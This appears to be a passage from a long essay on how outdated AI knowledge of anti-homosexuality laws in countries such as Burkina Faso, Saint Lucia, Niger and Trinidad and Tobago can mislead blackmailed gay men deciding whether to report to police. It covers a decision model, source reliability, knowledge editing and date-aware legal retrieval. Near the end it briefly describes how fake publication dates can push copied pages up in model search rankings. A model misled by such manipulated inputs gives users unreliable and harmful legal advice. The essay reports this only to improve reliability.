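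Far more people have been taken into custody than imprisoned after a trial. On 7 August an investigating judge ruled on the cases of 99 men, clearing 28 and dropping the HIV charges against the other 71, who were left to face charges of unnatural acts. Some of the 28 had already spent months in detention. A man deciding whether to report a crime needs to know the risk of arrest as well as the risk of conviction.

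### What case files cannot show

In both Yeumbeul and Rufisque, police detained a man who came to report extortion. These two cases don't show how often this happens, because nobody has published how many gay men in Senegal reported extortion and went home safely.

Suppose these were the only two such detentions in 2026. If ten gay men had reported extortion that year, the risk of detention would have been one in five, and if 1,000 had, it would have been one in 500. The known cases fit both figures, but the two would lead to quite different advice.

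Journalists and rights groups are unlikely to record a case in which a gay man reports a crime without trouble. He has no reason to contact them, and he may not have told the police about his sexuality. Human Dignity Trust's profile of Senegal states that those who report crimes often face arrest and detention, but it doesn't give a figure.

Case files also omit some harm, because officers who take a bribe to let a complainant go don't record it. A man who knows a sympathetic officer, or whose evidence reveals little about him, is more likely to go to the police than one who expects trouble, so even a complete record of everyone who reported would understate the risk for those who didn't. The Kenyans who testified against their blackmailers in Nairobi had support from rights groups, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a man who went to the police alone.

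A survey could fill part of the gap by asking victims whether they reported the crime, how much they revealed and what the police did. It would need to include people who have never contacted a rights group and, in Senegal, avoid creating a list of their names. The campaign group Jamra already claims to have a list of 635 gay people, which it wants to use to get LGBT organisations shut down.

### Where the acts are legal

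Reporting a crime can be risky even where same-sex relations are legal, because the police can use other offences against the person reporting. Jordan has no law against sex between consenting adults of the same sex, yet *All This Terror Because of a Photo* describes a gay man there who reported online extortion and was himself sentenced to prison under a cybercrime provision on promoting prostitution. Russia doesn't ban same-sex acts either, but a transgender woman who reported a robbery there was fined under its "propaganda" law. Since the state declared the LGBTI movement extremist, the authorities have also raided clubs and charged people with extremism, according to ILGA World.

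Many victims avoid going to the police even where same-sex relations are legal. *A long way to go for LGBTI equality* (2020) reports on a 2019 survey by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights of about 140,000 LGBTI people in 30 European countries, none of which punished same-sex relations. Only 14 per cent of victims of a physical or sexual attack had reported the most recent one to the police. About a quarter of those who did not report it said they feared a homophobic or transphobic reaction. The survey was online and open to anyone, so the percentages may not hold for LGBTI people in general. They also measure victims' willingness to report rather than how the police would treat them, which victims can misjudge.

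No study seems to have directly measured whether reporting a crime becomes safer after decriminalisation. *The Impact of Sodomy Law Repeals on Crime* (Ciacci and Sansone, 2023) comes closest. American states repealed their sodomy laws at different times, and the paper compares changes in arrests in states that had just repealed with changes in states that had not. Arrests for disorderly conduct, prostitution and other sex offences fell after repeal. This is some evidence that ending a ban makes officers less likely to arrest gay men on other grounds.

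But a gay man who was less likely to be arrested in a park may still have met contempt when he reported a robbery, and police in Bridgetown or Windhoek today may behave differently from American police in those decades. A rise in reports after repeal wouldn't settle the question by itself either, because it could mean that victims had come to trust the police or that there were more crimes to report.

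Trinidad and Tobago may offer the best chance to learn whether the law itself makes people afraid to report crimes, because its ban ended in 2018, returned in March 2025 and ended again in November 2026. If it does, the proportion of gay victims who went to the police should have risen after the 2018 ruling and fallen after the 2025 one. Police files won't show this, since they usually don't record a victim's sexuality and omit unreported crimes. Someone would have to ask the victims, and those who were robbed or blackmailed in 2025 would already have to recall events from more than a year ago.

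## How a wrong legal premise changes the advice

When an assistant gets the law wrong, its advice usually goes wrong too, because the advice depends on the law. If two men in different countries ask an outdated model the same question, it can falsely reassure one that same-sex relations are legal or that reporting is safe, and falsely warn the other that same-sex relations are illegal or that reporting is dangerous.

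### The same question in Ouagadougou and Castries

Suppose the man being blackmailed lives in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, and asks in December 2026. The assistant can't search the web, and its knowledge stops in June 2025, shortly before the country first banned same-sex relations. It tells him that they are legal and that he should take his phone to the police.

At the station he explains what the photographs show. Burkina Faso's new family code punishes "homosexual acts or similar practices", and behaviour likely to promote them, with two to five years in prison, according to Human Dignity Trust's *Law No.012-2025/Alt of 1 September 2025*. The fine can reach 10 million CFA francs (about €15,000). The officer has the man's own account of an offence as well as the pictures. International IDEA's *Burkina Faso* (2025) notes that if he is a foreigner, the authorities can expel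 him after his sentence.

An assistant working from the wrong premise also has no reason to suggest a lawyer first, or to ask whose names are on the man's phone. It might even tell him that the blackmailer has nothing to report him for. But in *Burkina Faso’s LGBTQ community fears ‘witch hunt’* (2025), an Agence France-Presse report published by Erasing 76 Crimes, a local activist called Alex said of the new law that people "can out us to the authorities".

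It is harder to tell how often police there turn on a complainant. Erasing 76 Crimes' *Two years in prison for homosexuality in West Africa* (2025) describes the first known conviction, of a foreigner sentenced to 24 months in prison, a fine and expulsion. The justice ministry did not explain how he came to police attention, so the case is evidence of enforcement, not of what happens to people who report crimes. All Out's *Burkina Faso*, an undated campaign page, states that police have summoned people to stations under false pretences, but gives no details. Melanie Nathan, who runs the African Human Rights Coalition, sees a "near-total absence of safe reporting avenues". She is an advocate, but a man in Ouagadougou would be unwise to ignore her judgement.

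The same man in Castries, the capital of Saint Lucia, would get outdated advice from the same assistant. The High Court struck down the country's ban on 29 July 2025, according to Metro Weekly's *Caribbean Court Strikes Down St. Lucia Gay Sex Ban* (2025), a month after the model's knowledge ends. The assistant would still tell him that sex between men carries up to ten years in prison and that a complaint could lead to his own prosecution, so he would pay instead of making one.

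By then the blackmailer's threat to tell the police had lost its legal force, but the assistant has advised the man as if it still had it. He may also miss protections he has. ECADE and Raise Your Voice Saint Lucia's *Expanding Engagement for Equity, Equality and Rights* (2026) describes a 2022 law that forbids public officers to discriminate against victims of domestic violence because of their sexual orientation. That law might help him if his blackmailer is a former partner, but an assistant that has just warned him against going to the police is unlikely to mention it.

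### A rule for weighing a complaint

A simple rule makes it possible to compare the two mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that the acts are now a crime where the man is. Let *r*₁ be the chance that a complaint harms him if they are, and *r*₀ the chance that it harms him if they are not. *L* is the size of that harm, and *B* is the benefit he can expect from police help, measured in the same units. Reporting is the better choice when

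*B* > *L*[*q*·*r*₁ + (1 − *q*)·*r*₀].

The right-hand side is the average harm from a complaint. *B* is also an average, so it already includes cases where the police take a statement and do nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r*₁ is 0.3, *r*₀ is 0.05, *L* is 10 and *B* is 1.5. If the acts are certainly legal, the expected harm is 10 × 0.05, or 0.5, and reporting leaves him 1.0 better off. If they are certainly a crime, the expected harm is 10 × 0.3, or 3.0, and reporting leaves him 1.5 worse off. At *q* = 0.4, the expected harm equals *B*, so reporting leaves him neither better nor worse off.

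An outdated *q* puts him on the wrong side of that point. In Ouagadougou, the assistant treats *q* as close to 0 when it is close to 1, so he files a complaint that looks worth 1.0 but leaves him 1.5 worse off. In Castries, it treats *q* as close to 1 when it is close to 0, so he gives up a complaint worth 1.0. On these numbers, false reassurance does 50% more harm than a false warning.

The rule simplifies a lot. Police who treat a man as a suspect probably won't do much about his blackmailer, so *B* should be lower where there is a ban. If *B* were 0.5 with a ban and 1.5 without one, the threshold would be about 0.29 instead of 0.4.

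#### When the law hardly matters

The advice depends on the law only when *B*/*L* lies between *r*₀ and *r*₁. In the example, *B*/*L* is 0.15, between 0.05 and 0.3. In the table, one invented number changes at a time.

| Change from the example | Expected harm if legal | Expected harm if a crime | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 3.0 | Report if *q* is below 0.4 |
| Police rarely use the ban (*r*₁ = 0.08) | 0.5 | 0.8 | Report, whatever the law |
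| Police harm gay complainants even without a ban (*r*₀ = 0.25) | 2.5 | 3.0 | Don't report, whatever the law |
| Police would do little to help (*B* = 0.4) | 0.5 | 3.0 | Don't report, whatever the law |
| He is in immediate danger (*B* = 4) | 0.5 | 3.0 | Report, whatever the law |
| The harm would be twice as bad (*L* = 20) | 1.0 | 6.0 | Report if *q* is below 0.1 |

Before the ruling, Saint Lucia may have been close to the second row, since its ban was "rarely enforced", according to Human Rights Watch's *Saint Lucia High Court Decriminalizes Same-Sex Conduct* (2025). If *r*₁ was already near *r*₀, a warning about prosecution would have been a poor guide even while the ban was in force. But even if police never went to people's homes to enforce the ban, an officer could still have been tempted to use it when a man brought in the evidence himself.

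The row on unhelpful police may also apply to Saint Lucia. In a 2025 study by ECADE, an alliance of LGBTQ groups in the eastern Caribbean, people in Saint Lucia described officers mocking them or dismissing their reports. Some victims of sexual assault dropped their complaints because the police did nothing. A man in Castries who hears only that gay sex is now legal could expect more help from the police than he will get.

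### What a check is worth

The assistant could try to find out what the law is before anyone argues about which way to err, and the rule gives a value for that check. At *q* = 0.4, the man gains nothing on average whether he reports or stays at home. With a perfectly reliable check, he would report in the 60 per cent of cases where the acts are legal, gaining 1.0 each time, and stay at home in the rest, so the check is worth 0.6. At *q* = 0.9 it is worth only 0.1, because he would stay at home without the check and would almost certainly do the same after it.

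Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out when a doctor who isn't sure that a patient has a disease should order a risky test. The doctor should test only if the probability of disease is between two thresholds, and should withhold treatment below the lower one and treat above the higher one. If the delay and worry of checking the law count as a loss of 0.15 for the blackmailed man, he should check whenever *q* is between 0.1 and 0.85. A web search by the assistant causes him almost no delay or worry, so it is worth doing over a much wider range.

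But the estimate of *q* has to be realistic. A model trained before Burkina Faso's ban might put *q* at 0.01, which makes a check look worth 0.015. For the man in Ouagadougou, the check is actually worth 1.5, a hundred times as much. The model's confidence is therefore a bad reason to skip the search, and the rate at which such laws change is a better guide. At the Caribbean's recent rate of about 14 per cent a year, a two-year-old answer has roughly a one in four chance of being wrong.

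A check can also give the wrong answer. *Expanding Engagement for Equity, Equality and Rights* was submitted on 17 July 2025, twelve days before the Saint Lucia ruling, for a United Nations review the following January. It describes the ban as current and has "January 2026" on its first page. An assistant that relied on that date would give a false warning on the authority of the alliance that brought the court case. If a check is wrong one time in ten, its value at *q* = 0.4 falls from 0.6 to 0.48, which is still well worth having.

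Search results also differ in how strong they are as evidence. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating graded medical results as simply positive or negative leads doctors to test too little. Something similar probably applies to law. A dated judgment should change *q* a lot and an undated blog post only a little, so an assistant that treats both as "found a source" ignores much of the information it has found.

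### Whether to err towards warning

Sometimes the search fails and the assistant still has to answer. The usual argument for caution then goes like this:

1. An assistant often can't be sure whether a ban is in force.
2. If it wrongly reassures a man, the police may arrest him. If it wrongly warns him, he misses a chance to complain.
3. A wrong arrest is graver than a missed complaint and harder to undo.
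4. So an assistant in doubt should warn.

Even a careful lawyer in Ouagadougou would have had trouble saying whether Burkina Faso's new code was in force in October 2025. The president had signed it on 25 September, but Agence France-Presse reported in October that it had not yet come into effect, and Human Dignity Trust still describes the exact effective date as unclear.

An arrest is usually more serious too, but the comparison is between an arrest that might happen and a missed complaint that certainly will. In the invented example, the harm is nearly seven times the benefit, yet the tipping point is still 0.4 because only three complaints in ten lead to that harm even under a ban. Anyone who sets *L* at 10 because prison is terrible, and then leans further towards warning for the same reason, counts the harm twice.

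A reader may well want a higher *L*, and doubling it to 20 lowers the tipping point to 0.1. At 30, though, the expected harm reaches 1.5 even where the acts are certainly legal, so the man would gain nothing by reporting anywhere. A value of 30 is too cautious, because it would keep a blackmailed man away from the police even in Dublin.

The point that the damage can't be undone is stronger. A man who stays home tonight can report the crime next week, but he can't take back what he has told an officer. This is a good reason to wait until the law has been checked or a lawyer calls back, but a weaker reason for a warning that keeps him away for good, because waiting is also risky. The blackmailer may have set a deadline and can delete his account.

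The argument therefore supports a modest warning. An assistant that doesn't know the law can honestly say, "This may be a crime where you are, so find out before you tell the police what the photographs show." If it says, "This is a crime where you are," it is guessing, even if it means to be cautious.

#### The case against warning

One objection is that a man who robs or attacks someone through a dating app can do it again if nobody reports him. Metro Weekly describes a 2021 case in Jamaica in which three men used a fake profile to lure a man, robbed him, mutilated him and set him on fire. Its account doesn't suggest that an earlier complaint would have stopped them, but the case does show how serious a missed complaint can be.

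The rule leaves out the ways reporting can help people other than the victim. Joshua Arrayales, a law fellow at the Williams Institute, an American research centre, said in a statement that reports are essential for accurate crime statistics and for directing resources to prevention and support, according to The Advocate. If the benefit to others were worth 0.5 in the invented example, the break-even point would be 0.6 instead of 0.4. But only the man would go to prison, so he may count other people's safety if he wants to, and an assistant shouldn't count it for him.

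Extortion also depends on the victim's silence. In Benin Web TV's *Au Sénégal, la traque des homosexuels s’intensifie* (2026), activists report financial blackmail and forced outing, and many arrests follow anonymous denunciations and dating-app traps. A blackmailer can collect money as long as his victim fears the police more than he fears the blackmailer, and a false warning about the law adds to that fear. This is a serious objection to false warnings but hardly one to true ones. A gay man in Dakar has good reason to fear the police, and hiding that reason from him would not make them less dangerous to him.

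The hardest objection to answer seems to be that warnings keep alive a fear the law no longer justifies. Jason Jones, who brought the case against Trinidad and Tobago's ban, told CNN that living under it felt like living "in a bird cage", according to Metro Weekly. Yet the state had not enforced the ban in recent history, ETV Bharat reports. If an unenforced law could make someone feel that way, an assistant that keeps describing such a law after it has ended could do some of the same harm. Many gay people in Castries may also already feel safer than the assistant's warnings suggest. In 2024, a year before the court ruled, the founder of 758 Pride, a local group, said its members "feel sort of safe now", according to Erasing 76 Crimes.

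However, part of the fear is of the police rather than the law, and that part can outlast a ruling. After the Saint Lucia decision, the alliance ECADE (2025) argued that decriminalisation will mean little in people's lives without access to justice. In Trinidad and Tobago, a lawyer who works for an LGBTQ group said that filing a police report sometimes means "being laughed at", according to CAISO (2026). She said this in May, while the ban was still in force, and it is too early to know whether November's ruling has changed how police respond to such reports.

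An assistant can account for this by stating exactly what the risk is. A man in Castries needs to know that same-sex acts are legal and that police officers have mocked gay men like him. If the assistant says only that "reporting may be risky for gay men there", he will probably think he could go to prison.

### Options other than the police

The rule compares reporting with doing nothing, but the man has other choices, and some make sense whether or not there is a ban.

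Saving evidence is sensible under either law because it keeps a later complaint possible. But in Senegal, private messages can now bring police scrutiny, according to Gay Express' *Senegal Sends 71 Men To Court As Anti-LGBTQ+ Crackdown Intensifies* (2026). He needs the threat itself, the date, the account name and the payment details, but he doesn't need to carry every intimate conversation on his phone. He can keep copies somewhere an officer wouldn't look first. A lawyer may later want the whole exchange, since a few cropped screenshots are easy to dispute. Reporting the account to the dating app is also sensible, though it may warn the blackmailer.

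If he can find a local lawyer, talking to one is the best next step. A lawyer can tell him the current law and often something about *r*₁ and *r*₀ as well, such as which police station to avoid, so an hour with one is more useful than a perfect answer about the statute. But lawyers charge fees, and some will be too afraid to help, as Human Rights Watch found in Senegal.

LGBTQ groups can be cheaper and more welcoming, and CAISO has its own community lawyer. But whether this option is safe depends on the law. Niger punishes even indirect involvement with such groups, according to GCN's *Up to 40 people arrested in Niger under new law*. In Burkina Faso, Alex's group has continued by mixing its members with other communities at events and by visiting people at home. Another activist in the same report said that people were giving the authorities lists of places where LGBTQ people meet, so going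 in person could be a mistake.

The group may also no longer exist. Burkina Faso dissolved 118 associations and non-governmental organisations on 15 April 2026, without further justification, according to Amnesty International's *Burkina Faso* (2026). It is unclear whether any of them helped gay men. Still, an assistant that recommends a local group from memory should check that the group still exists, as well as checking the law. If the law on associations is uncertain, it should suggest a lawyer first.

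Foreigners can ask their consulate, which can usually provide a list of lawyers but can't overrule local law. They can also lose this help suddenly. Burkina Faso broke off diplomatic relations with France on 26 June 2026, in a communiqué published in allAfrica's *Burkina Faso* (2026). According to Benin Web TV's *Le Burkina Faso annonce la rupture de ses relations diplomatiques* (2026), consular services can in theory survive such a break but rarely do, and about 10,000 French citizens are registered in the country. A French citizen there may have to find out which country, if any, now looks after French interests.

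Blackmail victims can put themselves in danger by asking their own consulate for help. A Ugandan student blackmailed in Castries over photographs of himself with another man has little to fear from Saint Lucia's law, but if he explains the photographs to Ugandan diplomats, he is telling officials of a state that could imprison him for life.

When the law is uncertain, saving a record of the threats and speaking to a lawyer are still good advice almost everywhere. Contacting a group or a consulate is good advice only after a separate check. None of these steps helps a man whose attacker is at the door. In the invented example, he should call the police even under a ban if their help is worth more than 3.0, and an assistant should not make him read about penal codes first.

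### Who should decide

The man should decide. An assistant may know more than he does about *q*, if it has checked, and it may know a little about *r*₁ and *r*₀, but it can't know *L* or *B* unless he tells it. One man would rather spend a night in a cell than have his mother see the pictures, and another would lose his job and his residence permit after a single arrest. The same difficulty arose in medicine, where *The threshold model revisited* points out that the original threshold model did not explicitly include the values and preferences of the person deciding.

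He may also refuse to compare his options by average harm. The rule treats a 30 per cent chance of a harm of 10 as equal to a certain harm of 3, but many reasonable people would accept the certain harm rather than risk prison, and an assistant should not treat that choice as an error.

The assistant can ask whether the man is in danger now, what country he is in and what he fears most, but it shouldn't ask a frightened man to put numbers on any of this. After giving the date of its information, it could tell the man in Ouagadougou, "Same-sex relations are a crime in Burkina Faso, and telling the police what the photographs show could lead to your arrest. I suggest saving the threats and trying to speak to a lawyer before you decide." It could tell the man in Castries, "Private sex between men is legal in Saint Lucia, so the blackmailer can't have you prosecuted for it. Some people say officers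 there mocked them, so you may want to take someone with you."

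## How answers can be kept current

An assistant with web search could have found both Burkina Faso's ban and Saint Lucia's ruling if it had checked the right sources. However, sources don't always agree. In June 2026, ILGA World counted 65 countries that punish same-sex relations, while Erasing 76 Crimes counted 66, including Niger, which was not on ILGA World's list.

### Where an assistant can look

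ILGA World publishes new totals and maps every June from a database of laws. Its main count covers the 193 UN members, and since its 2020 report, *State-Sponsored Homophobia*, ILGA World has also tracked non-independent territories. Erasing 76 Crimes updates its list when there is news of a change. Human Dignity Trust, a legal charity that supports court challenges to these laws, keeps a profile of each country.

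Our World in Data, a British statistics site, has two datasets titled *Same-sex sexual acts legal* (2026). One uses figures from the researcher Jean-François Mignot, and the other uses Equaldex, a site where volunteers enter the laws. An assistant can also read the travel advice that governments write for their citizens, or the official gazette that printed the law.

| Source | What it covers | Updates | Main weakness |
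|---|---|---|---|
| ILGA World | UN members, including those that punish people without an explicit ban | New totals each June | The map can be months behind the law |
| Erasing 76 Crimes | Countries, some places outside the UN, and countries with only regional bans | Within days of the news | Old versions of the list stay online |
| Human Dignity Trust | Jurisdictions, with the offence and its history | After events, on no fixed schedule | Old text remains beside new |
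| Our World in Data, Mignot | 203 countries, as legal or illegal | 15 June 2026, next in June 2027 | The series ends in 2025 |
| Our World in Data, Equaldex | Sovereign states | 14 May 2026, next in May 2027 | The copy ages even if volunteers correct the original |
| Government travel advice | Risks to visitors | Varies by government | Says little about residents |
| Official gazette | The text of laws and decrees | Every issue | Hard to search, and usually omits court rulings |

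The yearly datasets are the easiest for software to read, but they go out of date soonest. Countries' statuses change a little over three times a year, so a yearly copy will be wrong about roughly three countries by the time it is replaced. Unless someone updates them early, both datasets will probably show Trinidad and Tobago's ban until mid-2027, more than six months after the Privy Council ended it. The Mignot page labels its statuses as of June 2026, but its data stop in 2025, so a model can't determine from that page whether the statuses reflect Niger's ban.

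A different problem is that pages people update by hand can contain inconsistent or outdated information. Human Dignity Trust's *Map of Jurisdictions that Criminalise LGBT People* gives the total as 66 jurisdictions, then 65 countries, then 66 countries, in the text around a paragraph about events in 2023. A visitor would look at the map, but a search tool usually gives a model only the text. The web address of Stewart's article on the 66 countries still contains the number 64. Erasing 76 Crimes' *68 countries where homosexuality is illegal* (2022) also remains online, and it lists Saint Lucia but not Mali.

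Stewart's map has separate colours for countries where a court is hearing a challenge to the law and for Sri Lanka, where parliament has a repeal bill. An assistant should use these colours to identify where its answers are most likely to become outdated.

Travel advice deserves more caution than its official status suggests. The British Foreign Office's pages show the date of the last edit and a second date, labelled "still current at", which is normally the day the reader opens the page. An assistant could easily mistake the second date for the day an official last checked the penal code. The advice is also written for British travellers, so it may leave out laws that mainly affect residents, such as whether a landlord in Niger must report a tenant.

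### Why 65 and 66 are further apart than they look

The two totals in June probably differ because ILGA World's map shows the position in May, before the press noticed Niger's ban. The map may already have been wrong then, depending on when the ban began, which is disputed.

But the lists count different things, so adding Niger to ILGA World's total would not make them match. The 2022 list from Erasing 76 Crimes had four entries outside ILGA World's main count: Gaza, the Cook Islands, Niue and Indonesia, where only some regions have bans. The Cook Islands and Niue have since ended their bans. Taking Gaza and Indonesia off the June list of 66 leaves 64 UN members, including Niger, while ILGA World's total with Niger would be 66.

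Under the same definition and on the same day, the two lists differed by two countries. This assumes that Stewart still used the 2022 rules in June, which seems likely, since 68 minus the six bans that had ended plus the four that had begun makes 66. Adding the changes since 2024 to ILGA World's earlier total also gives a gap of two. ILGA World probably counts two states that Stewart doesn't, but neither publication identifies them.

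The lists have differed for years. In 2017, ILGA World counted 72 countries and Erasing 76 Crimes counted 76, a difference that Erasing 76 Crimes called "a matter of categorization". An assistant can avoid the problem by looking up the man's country and ignoring the totals.

Even an up-to-date legal-or-illegal label can leave out how police and courts treat LGBT people. Before 2026, trackers could correctly list Niger as having no ban, but police there sometimes used the articles on public indecency and indecent assault to lock up LGBT people, according to Dalal. Front Line Defenders' *New anti-LGBTQ+ legislation in Niger increases risks faced by Human Rights Defenders* (2026) reports that a judge in Niamey lost his post in August 2025 after acquitting two young women of public indecency. The women later went to prison, according to RFI's *Niger criminalizes homosexuality in its new penal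 code* (2026).

### What a gazette can settle

An official gazette is the best evidence that a law exists. The German broadcaster DW cited Senegal's official journal when it reported that President Faye had signed the country's amendment. Washington Blade's *Niger recriminalizes homosexuality* (2026) dates the signature to 31 March, the day the news was reported, but the law is dated 27 March.

The right issue of an official journal can be hard to find. Journal officiel de la République du Mali (2026) is a series of dated documents in French that list each law by number and title. A search for "same-sex relations" would not match a title such as "law establishing the penal code". In Niger, 76 days passed between the date of the journal issue and the first reports of the ban. The ordinance's number is also uncertain, because Nigerdiaspora gives 2026-12 and Front Line Defenders gives 2026-09,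 though both date it 16 February.

In March 2025, almost a year before the ordinance, the new charter of Niger's military government prohibited LGBT practices without setting a penalty, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. Anyone keeping a list of places to recheck should have added Niger then.

### Changing what the model knows

Developers can retrain a model on newer text, but as the German and Vietnamese tests suggest, a later cutoff doesn't guarantee that the model learns a change or uses it. Retraining can also damage older knowledge, which a model needs when the photographs predate the current law. Prior and colleagues describe one design, LexTempus, that avoids this damage by freezing the main model and adding small trained components as the law changes. Software picks the component for the period in question. Like any training, LexTempus can only work after the new law has reached the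 training data.

A second method edits a single fact inside the model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treated one layer of a model as a store that links subjects to facts. A small, calculated change to that layer's weights made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A developer could in principle use the same method to add Niger's ban on the day the news broke.

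In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found that models edited to state a new fact often failed to adjust related answers. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. A model edited to state that Niger bans same-sex relations might still recommend an LGBT group in Niamey, although the same code punishes taking part in one.

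Web search lets a model answer without relying on its weights, but the results were uneven in the German test. Retrieval restricted by date did much better there, though someone has to build the collection of dated laws first. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of its past statutes, so Prior and colleagues used a privately run website. Human Dignity Trust reported in June that Niger's new code was not yet publicly available.

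To answer this question, a developer would need only a table of perhaps 200 countries and territories, with the offence, the dates it applied, the source and the date someone last checked it. Spending 15 minutes a month on each of the 193 UN members would take about 48 hours in total. Trinidad and Tobago would need four rows, because its status has changed three times, and a note that the final ruling may affect how courts treat acts from the months when the ban was back. The people keeping the table would still have missed Niger's ban until June unless they read the official journal.

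### Training a model to search by date

In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, LegalSearch-R1, to look for the version of Chinese law that fits the date of a case. It is built on Qwen-2.5-7B, which has about seven billion weights, and can search the web, open a page, or query a local collection of 16 major statutes in all their historical versions.

Every article in that collection carries the dates between which it applied. When a query arrives, another model extracts the date and the legal keywords, and the software discards every version that was not valid then. It ranks what is left in three ways: by exact keywords, by similarity of meaning, and by a standard measure of shared words. An article's final score is

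3/(60 + *r*₁) + 2/(60 + *r*₂) + 1/(60 + *r*₃),

where *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are its places in the three rankings. Because the date filter comes first, an expired article can't get through by matching the question well.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a good score. The model attempted each of 3,584 training questions several times, and each attempt was compared with the average for that question. The researchers gave extra weight to points in the planning where the model was uncertain, such as whether to put a year in a search query. Nobody showed the model how to write dated queries, but the number it wrote rose from about 100 to over 250 during training.

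On the main test, LegalSearch-R1 made 502 dated queries, while other search agents built on the same small model made between 97 and 227. The table compares it with the best of those agents and with DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model that answered without searching. Reciting an article means reproducing its wording in force in a given year, and consultation means answering a real person's legal question.

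| System | Reciting the right version | Consultation | Average of all seven tasks | Average without recitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalSearch-R1 | 96.7 | 35.2 | 55.9 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.3 | 43.0 | 50.6 | 48.4 |
| DeepPlanner | 54.0 | 20.3 | 39.2 | 36.7 |

Most of LegalSearch-R1's lead over DeepSeek comes from recitation, which is close to a lookup for a system with access to the statutes. Without that task, the two score nearly the same, which is still impressive for such a small model. On consultation, the task most like the blackmailed man's question, LegalSearch-R1 more than doubled its starting model's score of 14.8 but still scored lower than DeepSeek.

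Fan and colleagues also claim to improve temporal consistency by 57.7 to 80.3 per cent over all the systems they compared. The improvement over DeepSeek in the recitation scores is only 53 per cent, so the range must come from some other comparison.

Two limits matter for anti-homosexuality laws. First, the collection contains statutes but no judgments, so the same design would miss court rulings like Botswana's. Second, about two thirds of the test questions mention a year, but a man who has just received a threat mentions none, so the assistant has to work out whether the relevant date is today's, that of the photographs, or both.

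### One question, step by step

Suppose the man lives in Port of Spain, the capital of Trinidad and Tobago, and asks in December 2026 whether to report his blackmailer. If he is in immediate danger, the assistant should deal with that before doing any research. Otherwise it could proceed like this:

1. **Recognise that the law matters.** He hasn't asked about it. The cue is that his complaint would reveal a same-sex relationship to the police. The assistant should search even if it feels sure of the answer, because an outdated model can be very sure.
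2. **Find out the country.** It can ask where he is, explain that the law differs between countries, and offer a general answer if he would rather not tell it. It shouldn't guess from his language, since someone writing in French could be in Paris or Niamey. It doesn't need his name, and it needs his region only in a country like Indonesia.
3. **Search with the date.** "Trinidad and Tobago buggery law December 2026" is better than "is being gay illegal in Trinidad". A second query should look for the opposite result, a new ban or a reversed ruling. For Niger, the assistant should search in French as well. It should leave the details of the blackmail out of every query.
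4. **Read the judgment or the gazette.** Here that means the Privy Council's judgment of 10 November, and the paragraphs that state which offences it struck down.
5. **Check a second source.** It has to be independent. Many of the June articles on Niger repeat what Agence France-Presse or the Associated Press reported, so five of them may amount to two pieces of evidence.
6. **Look for an appeal or a new bill.** No appeal remains here, but Parliament could legislate. In 2024 this step would have turned up the state's appeal against the 2018 ruling.
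7. **Give the as-of date.** It should be the date of the newest reliable evidence.

The answer could then read:

> Sex between consenting men is legal in Trinidad and Tobago, as of mid-November 2026. The country's highest court struck down the ban on 10 November, so older pages that mention prison are out of date. Your blackmailer is committing a crime and you can report him. Some gay people there have said officers laughed at them, so you may want to take someone with you or speak first to CAISO, an LGBTQ group with its own lawyer. It will help to save the threats, the dates and his account details before you block him, and to avoid paying if you can. If he is threatening to come to your home, it's safest to call the police now.

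The assistant leaves out the Privy Council's reasoning because it wouldn't change what he does tonight. If he asks how a court in London could decide this, the assistant can explain then.

### When search fails or sources conflict

When it can't search, the assistant should state the law as it last knew it, the date of that information, and any reason to doubt it. To the man in Ouagadougou it could write, "In June 2025, where my information ends, sex between men was not a crime in Burkina Faso. I can't check whether that has changed, and neighbouring Mali had just introduced a ban. It would be safer to find out before you tell the police what the photographs show." It can suggest that he ask a lawyer or read the Human Dignity Trust's country profile. He may want to open that page in a private window, in case an officer looks through his phone.

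When sources conflict, the assistant should first check whether they describe different events. Human Rights Watch's *Niger 3 years of military rule deepens human rights crisis* (2026) dates Niger's code to March, the month of the journal issue, while most news reports date it to June, the month of the first press coverage.

These sources disagree about when the ban began, but they all agree that it now exists, and the assistant should say so plainly to a man in Niamey who asks in December. The start date matters if the blackmailer's photographs date from April 2026. In that case the assistant should explain that the ban may or may not have applied then, and that a lawyer would have to check.

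If sources disagree about whether a ban exists, the AI should give the user both positions, with their dates, and explain which is better supported. The user should treat the ban as possible until a lawyer or the official text settles the question. Telling the user only that "the situation is complicated" would not help them decide what to do.

### What developers' own rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, already asks for much of this. Its 2025 editions tell the model to express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does, and to take particular care when the stakes are high. They rank responses from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. On legal questions, the model should inform users without telling them definitively what to do, and keep any disclaimer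 short.

The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 asks the model to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also asks Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want, which applies to the man in Nairobi whose assistant had information about Kenya's ban but didn't mention it. The constitution treats needless caveats as a fault and unhelpful answers as having downsides of their own.

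The instruction in Anthropic's system prompt to warn about old information and point to web search is more practical. General rules about uncertainty help only if the model has low confidence in its answer. A rule to search whenever a complaint could expose a same-sex relationship would work better because it applies regardless of confidence.

Both documents discuss the law mainly as a limit on what the assistant may do or help with, but here the local law is part of the danger to the user. In Senegal or Niger, a cautious developer might worry that helping a gay man counts as "promotion". Explaining what the penal code punishes and how to find a lawyer isn't promotion in any ordinary sense, and the developers' rules would be clearer if they addressed this case.

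### Two objections

One objection to relying on search is that it can return outdated pages. A search for Niger's penal code may well return the old *Code pénal* (2018), which is still on a United Nations website and contains no general ban on same-sex acts. Copied pages are worse because the copying can introduce errors. *Gay rights around the world* lists countries that criminalise "sexual outing between males", apparently because software swapped words in a stolen text to disguise the copying. News reports can also mislead. The Washington Blade headline on Niger uses "recriminalizes", which wrongly implies that Niger had an earlier ban.

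Preferring recent pages doesn't solve this. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added made-up publication dates to passages without changing the text, and models that rank search results moved the passages with newer dates up. A copied page with this year's date could therefore outrank the original.

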